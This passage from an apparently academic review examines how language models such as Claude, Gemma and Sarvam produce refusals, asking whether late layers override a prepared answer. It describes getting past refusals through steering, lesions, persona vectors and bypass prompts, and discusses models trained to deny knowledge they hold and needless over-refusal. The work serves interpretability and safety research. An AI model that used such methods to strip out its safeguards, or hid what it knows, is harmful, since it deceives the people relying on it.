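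Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited those features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make it refuse the Jordan question, although under the simple formula it should have been. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

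The default can also fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually produced a refusal. Apparently, recognising the name was enough to turn off the default even though the model lacked the answer.

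### Tonic inhibition and the go signal

The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, work similarly. Their output neurons fire continuously and hold back movements, which is called tonic inhibition. When a person selects an action, other neurons silence the ones holding it back, and the movement goes ahead. In Claude, the "can't answer" features correspond to the neurons that hold back movement, and recognising Michael Jordan corresponds to the signal that silences them.

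This is the reverse of the stop-signal task, where a person acts unless a stop signal arrives in time. A tonic brake prevents action until a go signal releases it. A model that refuses by default should therefore refuse when it fails to recognise something, and answer wrongly when it recognises something it shouldn't have. The Batkin and Karpathy examples fit these predictions.

The comparison with the basal ganglia is weaker on timing, because neurons there are already firing when the go signal arrives. The graph for Batkin explains the first word of the apology, which the model produces after reading the name, so it doesn't show that the "can't answer" features were active before the question. "By default" describes which inputs these features need, and they might receive all of those inputs in the same forward pass. With Jordan, the positive and negative inputs could cancel before the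 features became active, in which case the features would never have been suppressing an answer.

Refusal by default is the strongest candidate for proactive control found so far, but it is not a confirmed case. Its trigger fits, because the chat format drives it and is in place before the user asks anything. To count as proactive in Braver's sense, it would also have to be active before the question and affect how the model processes the question. Researchers could test this by measuring the "can't answer" features after the chat begins but before the question, then changing them only at that point and seeing whether the answers change.

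### Is refusing harmful requests also a default?

Lindsey and colleagues found the opposite mechanism for harmful requests. Features for particular harms have to activate the refusal features, so the model refuses only after detecting signs of harm.

Claude refuses when it doesn't recognise a person's name, but its default for harmful requests seems to be to answer. When it failed at first to recognise the disguised request for a weapon, it began to answer. A model that refused every request until it had recognised it as safe should have refused that one from the first word.

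This comparison comes from a few prompts and one model, and the usual way of finding a refusal direction can't confirm it. That method subtracts the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, so it gives the same direction whether harmful requests turn refusal on or harmless requests turn it off. For example, the difference is 4 if the refusal signal normally sits at 1 and a harmful request raises it to 5, but also if the signal normally sits at 5 and a harmless request lowers it to 1. Telling these cases apart requires a third measurement, such as the level of the signal before the model receives a request.

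Two findings by Siu and colleagues would fit the idea that MLPs push towards refusal on every request and attention adjusts that push. First, attention components account for the largest differences between harmful and harmless requests, while MLPs make smaller and more evenly distributed contributions. We would expect this if part of the MLPs' output were the same for both kinds of request, but also if MLPs wrote little towards refusal on either. Second, on harmless requests, attention components tend to write either at right angles to the refusal direction or against it, and writing against it could be the equivalent of a go signal.

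*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), which compared 18 pairs of base and chat models, gives MLPs a different role. In the base models, attention already carried information about harm, especially in the early layers. In the chat versions, MLPs wrote most of the refusal signal that was specific to harmful prompts. In six reasoning models, harm remained detectable throughout the chain of thought, but the MLPs wrote strongly towards refusal mainly at the start of the final answer, which would not be expected if a brake on answering were always on.

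These results don't rule out a constant push towards refusal. An MLP could add a fixed amount on every request and more when the request is harmful. But these models answer most harmless requests, so the fixed amount would be too weak to cause a refusal by itself. Unless attention has to cancel it before the model can answer, it only reduces the evidence of harm needed for a refusal. The "can't answer" features in Claude, by contrast, can cause a refusal without any evidence against the question.

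## Refusal written or suppressed in the late layers

In many of the models described so far, the strongest push towards refusal occurs in layers near the output. Researchers sometimes call this late-layer suppression, but the phrase can describe three different events. The late layers might raise the score of a refusal word that had scored low until then, lower the score of a leading compliant word, or lower the score of a leading refusal word so that the model answers.

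With invented scores for a 32-layer model, the three cases look like this:

| What the late layers do | "Sure", layer 20 → 32 | "Sorry", layer 20 → 32 | First word written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a refusal | 1 → 1 | 1 → 5 | Sorry |
| Suppress compliance | 5 → 1 | 3 → 3 | Sorry |
| Suppress a refusal | 3 → 3 | 5 → 1 | Sure |

The late layers perform late override in the human sense only when they suppress a compliant response that was, until then, the stronger one. There may be nothing to override when they write a refusal, and when they suppress a refusal, they override the refusal rather than compliance.

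Writing a refusal and suppressing compliance are easy to confuse because a model's choice between two words depends only on the difference between their scores. In this example, the score for "Sorry" minus the score for "Sure" rises from 0 to 4 when the late layers write a refusal, and from −2 to 2 when they suppress compliance. Both changes are +4, so a study that reports only the change can't distinguish the two cases.

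### Harm in the middle, refusal at the end

The most detailed study of late writing is *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, by Ramakrishna Kompella and Aadit Mahajan. They examined Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages, with 19 layers numbered 0 to 18. Models like this often refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in Hindi or Tamil. They wanted to know whether the model fails to detect the harm in those languages or detects it and answers anyway.

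They used 100 harmful prompts, each with a closely matched benign one, in six languages. A probe identified a prompt's language 99.6% of the time at layer 1, but only 40% of the time at layer 11, where guessing would give 17%. The middle layers apparently drop much of the language-specific information. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions were also nearly the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. So the model does detect harm in all six, although the English signal is stronger.

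The researchers then compared activations at the point where the model gives its verdict, subtracting the average for responses that complied from the average for those that refused. The length of this difference was 2.2 at layer 4, 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. It was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 at any layer (up to 0.15 for single languages at layer 11). Between representing harm and producing a refusal, the network therefore has to convert the harm signal into a quite different one rather than just amplify it.

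The contrast may be less sharp than it looks, for two reasons. The harmfulness direction comes from the prompt and the refusal direction from the verdict, and a model could represent related things differently at the two positions. Activations at layer 18 also have unusually large norms in general, so some of the growth may be unrelated to refusal.

Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its layers have many small feed-forward networks ("experts") instead of one MLP, and send each token to only a few of them. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. The English list shared five to seven experts with each Indian language's list at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18. They suggest that this smaller overlap explains why a harm signal common to all the languages leads to refusal in one but not another.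 The evidence is correlational, but it fits the informed compliance described earlier, in which a model recognises harm and answers anyway.

### Why one push fades and repeated pushes work

If the late layers simply read off the harm signal, strengthening it in the middle of the network should produce a refusal at the end. Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 and used the logit lens to follow a refusal word through the rest of the forward pass. These are the natural logarithms of its probability:

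| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added direction | −6.05 | −10.60 | −17.51 | −38.39 |
| With it | −4.35 | −8.98 | −16.89 | −39.70 |
| Change | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

A gain of 1.70 makes the word about 5.5 times as likely. Most of that gain remained at layer 12, but at the output the word was about a quarter as likely as it would have been without adding the direction. Adding the direction at several layers made the gain last one or two layers longer, and nothing the researchers tried in a single pass affected layers 15 to 18.

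The geometry probably explains much of this. A vector along the harmfulness direction hardly points towards refusal words, so it can raise their final scores only if later layers convert it into one that does. Those layers also add much larger vectors, and the model rescales the total before scoring the vocabulary, so a fixed addition from layer 10 has less and less effect.

The test may also have been hard to pass. A log-probability of −38 is less than 1 chance in 10 quadrillion, which suggests that the model was about to write something else. Reasoning models usually write their working first, so the refusal word could be almost impossible at that position even when a refusal comes later.

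Adding the direction again at every generated token had a much larger effect. The model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered (95% interval 50% to 78%), but only 4% of the benign ones. A random direction of the same length produced refusals on about 13% of the harmful prompts.

Repetition can work where a single push fails because its effects carry over from token to token. Each push changes the later layers at that token, and the key-value cache keeps a record of the change for later tokens to look up. It can also change which word the model writes, and that word goes back in at the bottom of the network. To take an invented case, suppose each push has a 1% chance of turning the model's reasoning towards refusal, and the chances are independent. Over 100 tokens, the chance that at least one push succeeds is

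1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Kompella and Mahajan conclude that refusal is determined over the course of generation, not in one pass. But one of their tests followed a single word through one pass, while the other counted refusals in whole responses. Adding the direction once, at the end of the prompt, and then counting refusals would be a fairer comparison. The researchers also added the direction repeatedly themselves, so the result shows what a sustained harm signal can do, but not whether the model normally sustains one.

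In a separate sweep, steering was also less effective at later layers, producing refusals in 93% of cases at layer 8, 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Kompella and Mahajan take this as a sign that the model commits to refusing or complying around layers 11 and 12. It could also mean that the layers able to turn a harm signal into a refusal come before layer 14, or just that a steering vector of fixed size is weaker relative to the larger activations in later layers. On any of these readings, what happens in the last few layers depends on processing well before them.

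### A writer and an opposer

To find what writes the refusal, the researchers estimated how much each component contributes to the score of a refusal word. They multiplied each number the component writes by the gradient of the score with respect to that number, and added up the results:

contribution ≈ Σₖ aₖ × (∂score/∂aₖ)

The total estimates how far the score would fall without the component. Because the gradient is computed through the later layers, the estimate includes effects that pass through other components.

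On prompts the model refused, the experts in layer 18 contributed +9.5 towards refusal, and attention in the same layer contributed −8.9. All other components contributed close to zero. So even when the model refuses, one of its last components contributes strongly against refusal.

The attention component works against refusal, which is the opposite direction from late override. If it suppresses anything, it suppresses the refusal. Within a layer, attention also writes before the feed-forward block, so it may reduce what the experts go on to write, but it can't cancel something they have already written. Because the researchers followed a refusal word and no compliant one, their figures can't show whether a compliant answer had been leading.

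Halving the output of layer 18's attention made the model refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had answered, and only one of 35 benign prompts. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 9%. The attention output therefore suppresses some refusals. But it doesn't simply suppress them, since cutting it to a quarter restored fewer refusals (37%) rather than more, and nearly doubled perplexity. Doubling the output of the experts produced refusals on three prompts, but only six were tested and the text was degraded. Altering only the few attention heads that seemed most responsible had no effect.

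The same pair of opposing components appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model. The largest contribution towards refusal was +10.2, at layer 47, and the largest against it was −10.2, from attention at layer 40. The opposing component again came before the writer, by seven layers. Amplifying the writer was less useful in this model. It raised the refusal rate by 24 percentage points at best, to 59%, and stronger amplification made the output incoherent.

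Kompella and Mahajan acknowledge several limitations. They studied one model in depth. The Qwen model was not a reasoning model, so they could not use it to test their claim that refusal builds up over generation. A language model judged which responses were refusals. They measured the interventions on different sets of prompts, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. When they broke the score down more directly, large positive and negative terms appeared side by side in the last two layers, which they call typical of such breakdowns near the output.

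### When a refusal becomes readable

The late arrival of "sorry" in Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned earlier, also looks like evidence for a late decision. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* tracked 17 refusals that begin "I'm sorry, but I". "Sorry" was the top prediction for none of them at block 18 of 28, for 14 at block 22, and for all 17 by block 23.

The same experiment gives a good reason not to treat this as the point where the model decides to refuse. The researchers also tracked the word after that opening, which was "cannot" or the start of "can't" or "don't". By then the model has already apologised and written "but I", so there is little doubt that it is refusing. Yet this word, too, was the top prediction in none of the 17 refusals at block 18 and in only 10 at block 22. Since a word can become the top prediction late even when the refusal is no longer in question, its lateness is weak evidence of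 when the model decided to refuse.

Other measurements detect the refusal earlier. In the same study, a linear readout at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted refusals almost perfectly in seven models, with an AUC between 0.992 and 0.996. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) While Sarvam-30B was generating text in Indian languages, the logit lens showed English words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful" by layer 9 of 19.

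The raw logit lens is less reliable further from the output. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) used a "tuned" lens, which learns a correction for each layer to bring its reading closer to the final output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the word that opens a refusal became steadily more likely from about layer 11 of 32, and more so for questions the model usually refused than for those it never refused. This looks like a gradual build-up with no sudden reversal at the end, but because the correction is trained to predict the final output, the tuned lens works partly as a probe. It may detect at layer 11 that a refusal is coming before the model has done anything to write one.

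*Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) measured how well a refusal direction at each layer of Qwen3.5-VL-27B predicted whether the model would refuse. The AUC first passed 0.95 at layer 31 of 64 and reached 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55. Prediction improves late in the network, but most of the information is present by the middle.

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) divide the process behind needless refusals into three phases and place the decision in the last. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks on sensitive text, such as judging the sentiment of an alarming sentence. In the early layers, a probe could already identify the task, though mostly from the standard wording of the instruction. In the middle layers, activations clustered by task, most clearly at layer 12, and the prompts that the model needlessly refused sat inside their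 task's cluster, only slightly displaced from the ones it answered. In the late layers, according to the researchers, task-specific attention heads commit the model to refusing.

The evidence for the last phase is weaker than for the first two. To test it, Maskey and colleagues copied the output of one attention head at a time from a prompt the model answered into one it refused. The best heads, in layers 29 and 30, reversed the refusal in 3 of 49 cases, and none of the heads they tested reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. They infer that many components together commit the model to refusing. That may be right, but we would also see almost no reversals if the refusal had been settled earlier, or at other token positions. They acknowledge that these experiments don't identify the circuits responsible.

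Their account would also not amount to late override even if it were correct. If a needlessly refused prompt's activations lie close to those of answered prompts in the middle layers, the model could already be preparing an answer, or it could not yet be favoring either an answer or a refusal.

### Late suppression of refusal

Late layers can work against a refusal, as the attention component in Sarvam-30B does. *First Token Matters* found another example in reasoning models, whose late layers suppress refusal words at the start of the chain of thought.

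Persona may also affect whether a model expresses a refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered two small chat models towards a compliant persona, and both refused far less often. Removing the persona direction in a band of late layers brought refusals back, in one model almost to the normal rate, while removing a random direction did not. The persona and refusal directions were not opposites, so the steering did not simply cancel the refusal direction. Zhong and Li conclude that the models still compute a refusal, but that the persona blocks its expression in the late layers.

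The location of that gate is less certain than its existence. Zhong and Li added the persona direction in the late layers, so it could not have changed what the earlier layers computed from the prompt, and removing it at an earlier layer could not have helped. In the model with the clearest recovery, they removed the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which largely undoes the steering. More than half of that model's replies under steering were also incoherent, so steering did more than switch off a refusal. The experiment shows that a change late in the network can block a refusal, but not that the late layers normally determine whether a model expresses one.

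If such a gate exists in ordinary use, its closest human counterpart is a failure to stop a response. In the stop-signal task, a person can detect the signal, begin to stop, and still press the button. A language model that computes a refusal and then answers would be similar, although in the race model the stop process fails because it finishes too late, while in the language model something would be actively suppressing the refusal.

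### Is late writing just how models produce words?

The main objection to treating late writing as a form of control is that late layers do much the same for every word a model produces. Researchers studying the small GPT-2 model found attention heads that lower a word's score when earlier layers predict it and it already occurs in the text, which they called copy suppression. Others divided the forward pass into stages, the last of which sharpens a prediction that is largely in place. If the late layers are doing this when a model refuses, the refusal is written late because of how the model produces every word.

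Newer results strengthen this objection. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B, the model in which "sorry" becomes the top prediction at block 22 or 23. Rana tested it on 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France. Through layer 21, the logit lens gave the right answer a probability near zero. Answers such as "Paris" emerged only in layers 22 to 27. Since ordinary answers appear at the same depth, the timing of "sorry" is not evidence of anything specific to refusal.

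As in Sarvam-30B, components opposed each other in Rana's prompts. The late feed-forward blocks pushed towards the expected word, and attention in the last layers pushed against it. The signs are the same as in Sarvam-30B. The balance was much less even, but he measured it differently. A component that pushes against whichever word the model is about to produce would appear to oppose refusal whenever the model is about to refuse.

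Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, provide further support, though they draw a different conclusion. They copied activations from a harmless prompt into the run for a nearly identical harmful one, and measured how much closer this brought the prediction of the next word to the harmless run:

effect = distance before copying − distance after copying

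The effect is the drop in distance between the two predictions, so a fall from 1.6 to 1.2 is an effect of 0.4. Across six small models, the largest effects came from late layers, mainly from their MLPs. Ganguli and Moraffah describe these as the components that cause harmful output. But the measure only shows which components carry the difference between the two prompts, and it would give the same result for two prompts about different fruit. Several of the six were base models, which also showed the late effect even though they have no trained refusal for the late layers to write or suppress.

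Rana's main experiment also shows what a real late override might look like. Before each question, he added an instruction not to use the expected word. The following figures are for prompts on which the model would otherwise have given that word at least 80% of the time. When the model obeyed, the word's probability rose through the late layers as usual, peaked around layer 25, and then fell, ending at an average of 0.22 instead of 0.93. When it disobeyed, the probability kept rising, to 0.86. In the cases where the model had obeyed, replacing the activations at layer 27 with those from a run without the instruction raised the word's probability by 0.38 on average, so suppression in the late layers was lowering it.

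This comes closer to the human pattern than anything found so far for refusal, because a response gains support and then loses it. It also shows why depth and token position need to be kept separate. The rule came before the question, as in a test of proactive control, and a person who had prepared well might never have been tempted by the forbidden word. The model still seems to have applied the rule as a correction in the late layers. However, the curves are averages, so they don't show that the word was in the lead on every prompt before it fell. The instruction also names the word, which could have made it more active. In 13% of the cases where the model obeyed, the instruction had raised the word's probability.

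### What would answer the objection

The best reply so far comes from *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, which compares base models with their chat versions. On harmful prompts, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' push towards refusal in the base models, about what an even spread would give, and 64% in the chat versions. To check that the MLPs had not simply started writing more strongly towards all words, the researchers compared refusal words with 16 matched sets of other words. The push towards refusal words was 1.1 times the typical push towards the other sets before chat training and 4.2 times afterwards. Chat training therefore adds something late in the network that is specific to refusal words.

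These findings are consistent with the view that late layers only format the output. On that view, a base model's late layers have no refusal to sharpen because the model isn't about to refuse. After training, the model is about to write refusal words, and the late layers sharpen them as they would any other words. The control words don't rule this out, because the model wasn't about to write those either. The score also subtracts support for compliant words from support for refusal words, so what the paper calls refusal writing could partly be the suppression of compliance.

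A better control would be another stock opening that the model actually uses, such as the "Certainly" that begins many chat models' harmless answers. If "Certainly" and "I'm sorry" strengthen at the same depth, in the same components and with the same opposition from attention, then late writing is a feature of stock openings in general rather than of refusal. Researchers would also have to report the scores for refusal words and compliant words separately. Under the formatting account, the compliant word should never lead on a refused request, whereas under late override it should lead and then fall, and do so more on refused requests than on others. The forbidden word seems to lead and then fall in this way in Rana's experiment.

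Disrupting the late layers directly would be a stronger test, since the two accounts predict different failures. If those layers only put a refusal into words, the model should still refuse, but in odd or garbled language. If they overturn an answer, the model should give a coherent answer instead.

When Khindkar and Povarova lesioned harm features at layer 31 in Gemma 2 9B, as described above, the model complied more with harmful requests. Its remaining refusals also changed from statements like "I cannot provide instructions" to impersonal warnings that the request was dangerous. The formatting account predicts the change in wording but not the rise in compliance. However, the test was small, and a reply that complies after the lesion need not have existed in any form before it, since the model could have composed it afterwards, one token at a time.

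## Whether a refused answer is ever prepared

Late override requires the model to prepare a compliant response before refusing. A lesion that makes a model comply can't show that the model had already prepared such a response when it refused, so activations recorded during the refusal would be better evidence.

Gemma 2 9B refuses almost every request for the divorce rate in a particular occupation. Suppose someone asks about dentists. The model may have a figure stored in its weights, meaning that it would give one in other circumstances, but not carry that figure in its current activations. The figure may also be active, meaning that the activations carry it during the refusal, perhaps because the word "dentists" calls up many facts about dentists at once. Or the answer may be prepared, meaning that the model would write it if control did not intervene. Late override requires a prepared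 answer, because otherwise there is nothing to overturn. Similarly, a person asked about a colleague's salary can know the figure without thinking of it, think of it with no urge to mention it, or be about to say it.

### Reading refused answers from a neutral sentence

Shrivastava and Holtzman found that a model's activations often contain enough information to predict answers it refuses to give. They asked three small chat models (Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B) for numbers such as a country's average IQ or a politician's net worth. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people, and the average refusal rate was 63%. They then obtained the numbers with prompts that get round refusals, and trained linear probes to predict those numbers from the activations.

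To get the activations, the researchers gave each model a different text, which was only "This document describes" followed by the name of the country, occupation or person. They recorded the activation at the last token in every layer, tested the probes on names left out of the training, and reported the results for the best layer. For Gemma 2 9B, the correlation between predicted and actual numbers was above 0.9 for some attributes and around 0.7 for most, which means the predictions typically account for about half of the variation (0.7² = 0.49). The other two models did worse, with many correlations near 0.6, although the correlations for a country's average IQ exceeded 0.8 across models.

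Base models answer these questions without refusing, and probes trained on base models sometimes worked on the chat versions. These probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat models for many attributes, especially those of countries, but often did poorly on political leaders and invented people. Chat training therefore seems to leave at least some of the stored associations in place.

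The researchers also tested whether the probes' predictions matched the models' judgements in another task. They had the models compare random pairs, for instance by choosing which of two countries has more income inequality, and converted up to 15,000 choices per attribute into a score for each country. They used the Bradley-Terry model, in which

P(A chosen over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the two scores. A country with a score of 2 would win against one with a score of 1 about 73% of the time. In Gemma 2 9B, these scores had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the probes' predictions for two attributes of occupations, average IQ and the share of women.

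Shrivastava and Holtzman take this as a sign that the models actively use the information. But they did not change the information to see whether the comparisons changed with it. The models normally refuse the comparisons, so the researchers had to bypass those refusals too, and the results describe models that are answering. In one of the two examples, the share of women, Gemma 2 9B refused only about 10% of the direct questions, so that example is mostly not about refused knowledge.

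### From decodable to suppressed

These results seem to support late override. A probe can predict the answer, so the answer must be in the model, and since the model doesn't give it when asked, the model must be suppressing it. The paper's term is "suppressed generative behavior".

The conclusion does not follow, because the probed activations did not come from a refusal. When the model read that a document describes dentists, nobody had asked it about divorce, so it had no answer to hold back. The probes show that the model has stored knowledge it can use, but not what happens to that knowledge when the model refuses.

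The word "suppress" also has two meanings here. Training suppresses an answer if the base model would have given it and the chat model doesn't. Late override suppresses an answer that has started to form during a particular response. If a chat model refuses without starting to form an answer, only training has suppressed it.

The activations may not even contain the answer. The activation for a country might represent its wealth and region, and the probe might learn a formula that turns these into the infant mortality rate the model would give. The rate would then exist only in the probe's output. Shrivastava and Holtzman chose linear probes to make this less likely, but acknowledge that it is still possible.

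The researchers also trained probes on activations from the prompts that did produce answers. Most correlations rose, usually by more than 0.1 for one of the two kinds of prompt. They suggest this may be because models partly make up a number to suit the prompt instead of drawing on an existing representation. So activations tend to reveal more about an answer when the model is about to give it than when nobody has asked for it. The study does not include the measurement that matters for late override, which would come from a model that is refusing the question.

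### How far ahead models plan

A model could have an answer ready when it refuses only if models prepare answers before writing them. They must prepare the next word, since each forward pass computes it, but the evidence on whether they prepare later words is mixed.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In this couplet, steering towards another word worked only at the line break. They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. This is good evidence of preparation, because the features were active several tokens before the rhyme and changing them changed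 what Claude wrote. But the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some plans.

Open models seem to plan rhymes ahead less. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples, but Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never did, relying throughout on the last word of the first line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested smaller open models on 8,640 lines and also found that interventions at the line break did not change the rhyme.

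Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, used activations from the end of a prompt to predict properties of the whole response, such as its length or which animal would appear in a story, and they describe this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are stricter and count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write a particular word later and also shapes the words that lead up to it. By this standard, Qwen3 14B seldom plans a whole line of verse, but it does plan over short distances. When it completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" make it write "an" instead of "a".

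Hanna and Ameisen also repeated the animal experiment. In some models a probe could again predict the animal fairly well. They then took two prompts that led to different animals and copied the last token's activations at every layer from one prompt into the other. The model wrote the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually its choice didn't change. A probe that predicts a refused answer could likewise be detecting information that has little effect on what the model writes.

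Researchers who look for a prepared answer during a refusal and don't find one may have used the wrong method. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that steering sparse features at the last token of the prompt could change the rhyme word Gemma 2 2B was about to use. In the best case, the new word's probability reached 52%. Six other methods, including activation patching and ordinary steering vectors, never produced the target rhyme.

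Refusals of questions with short answers are the most promising place to look for a prepared answer. A model that seldom plans a line of verse is unlikely to have prepared a page of instructions before its first word. If the model does override something at that point, the overridden text is more likely to be an opening such as "Sure", or a single name or number.

### Reading activations during a refusal

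No study seems to have read a withheld answer from a model's activations while the model was refusing an ordinary harmful request. The closest work uses models trained to keep secrets.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One version of Gemma 2 9B gave advice suited to a female user but said it had no information about the user's gender. In examples the researchers picked for clarity, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders showed strong signals for "female" in a middle layer during the denial.

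For a more systematic test, Cywiński and colleagues gave such readings to a second model, which had to guess the secret. When the questions asked for the secret directly, the readings improved the second model's guesses about the user's gender and about a hidden instruction, but hardly helped it guess a secret word. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct question without accessing its secret, so the secret is active in only a fraction of responses. In the other responses, the knowledge would be stored but not active, and there would be no answer to override.

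*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) found that a model trained to give hints about a secret word often assigned that word a high probability in its middle-to-late layers. The model needs the word to produce good hints but not to refuse.

A secret can also be active without being a prepared answer. The first model had learned to use the user's gender in its advice, so "female" could be active for that reason rather than because the model was about to say it. Training can also make the readings misleading. In an earlier version of the study, fine-tuning had biased the activations towards the secret in general, so the readings worked unrealistically well. The researchers corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. As a control, they took the same readings from the original models. These helped the guesser only with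 the hidden instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

Claude's refusal to answer about Michael Batkin, a name it did not know, also gives some evidence of a competing answer. Lindsey and colleagues report that features related to sports pushed Claude to name a sport, but that the "can't answer" features had a stronger effect. So a push to comply can be present during a refusal. But Claude knew nothing about Batkin, so it could have prepared only a guess, and it refused because of that ignorance, not because of harm. The graph also shows only that one push was stronger, not that the model first favoured naming a sport and then reversed.

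### A measurement that could settle it

Shrivastava and Holtzman's questions would be a good starting point because each answer is a single number. Researchers could record the activations at the last template token when a model refuses to give the divorce rate for an occupation. They could then train a probe on these activations to predict the figure the model gives when it does answer, and test the probe on other occupations.

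A high correlation would not be enough, because the activations might only identify the occupation, leaving the probe to work out the divorce rate. As a control, the researchers could train another probe to predict divorce rates while the model refuses a different question about the same occupations, such as how many of their members have criminal records. The useful measure is the difference:

gain = r(asked about divorce) − r(asked about something else)

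where r is the correlation between the predicted and actual divorce rates. With invented numbers, correlations of 0.75 and 0.72 give a gain of 0.03, so the first probe would mostly be using general information about the occupation. Correlations of 0.75 and 0.45 give a gain of 0.30, which would suggest that the question had made the divorce rate active even though the model refused. The same comparison on responses where the model does answer would show how large a gain to expect from an answer that it goes on to write.

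Ma and Rui also warn that a flexible probe can do well by memorising its training labels. Shuffling the divorce rates among the occupations and retraining would test for this, because the correlation on new occupations should then fall to about zero.

A probe that predicts one number does not work for longer answers. The method Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* could help. It trains one network to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used this method to compare secret-keeping models with their original versions, and recovered the secret word in most cases.

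These descriptions need a control too. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes the usual objection that the describing network may just reconstruct the text the model is reading. A refused question already names its subject, so a description that mentions the subject proves little. To show that an answer was prepared, the description would have to include details of the answer that another model could not supply from the question alone. In a related check, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) asks the original model for the same information in 32 wordings to see whether it would directly state what the descriptions reveal.

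Even a large gain would show only that an answer was active. To test whether it was prepared, researchers could take a middle-layer activation at the last template token of the refused question about dentists' divorces, copy it into the same question about lorry drivers, and lesion refusal only in the later layers. If the model then gives the figure for dentists, the copied activation affected the answer. But the activation might have carried only the idea of dentists, and the later layers might have worked out the figure from that. Researchers could check this by copying the activation from a refused question about dentists' criminal records instead. If the model still gives the dentists' divorce rate, it probably had not prepared the figure when it refused.

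## Refusing after starting to answer or to reason

When a model breaks off a harmful answer partway through, the text shows that it had begun to comply. Stopping partway is therefore the clearest form of late override and the closest match to the stop-signal task, in which people try to cancel an action already under way. It is less clear what makes a model stop and why it stops at a particular word.

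### Waiting for the end of a sentence

The best-studied case is the disguised request that Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer and then refused. Lindsey and colleagues also traced what happened after the model spelled out the weapon's name. It produced the next few words mostly through copying and grammar, and those words restated the request plainly. Once they were in the text, the features for making the weapon were about 80% as strong as in the direct request, so the model had the information it needed to refuse.

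Claude usually carried on anyway. Just after the restatement, it had about a 5% chance of writing "I" and refusing. One word later, about 30% of continuations avoided giving the answer. If those were the only chances to stop, about a third of responses would have stopped at one of them (1 − 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.34). After one more word, Claude was partway through a list, and almost every likely continuation continued the list until the next comma or full stop. At the full stop, it wrote "However" and refused.

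The harmful-request features and some "new sentence" features, which respond to full stops, together produced "However". Another group of refusal features suppressed "However" and promoted "I", which would have started a refusal with no transition. The features therefore had opposing effects on how the model would refuse, as well as on whether it would.

The researchers then switched off the "new sentence" features. When they held the model's attention patterns fixed, Claude mostly stopped writing "However" and refused with "I" instead. When they let the attention patterns change, it kept complying. The end of a sentence therefore seems to make refusal possible mainly by changing what the model attends to. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude may have been ready to refuse but needed a new sentence to begin first. This would explain the delay, but the evidence comes from one request,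 and attribution graphs don't trace the change in attention, which seems to be the most important step.

Grammar probably delays a refusal because the model learned to write from human text, where people seldom abandon a sentence in the middle of a list. Mid-list, the model gives a much higher probability to a word that continues the answer grammatically than to the first word of a refusal.

This differs from the race model, in which a stop fails because it comes too late. Claude's harm signal was present several words before the sentence ended, but it was too weak to stop the answer until then. Claude also had another chance to stop at every token, whereas a person who has pressed the button can no longer stop that response.

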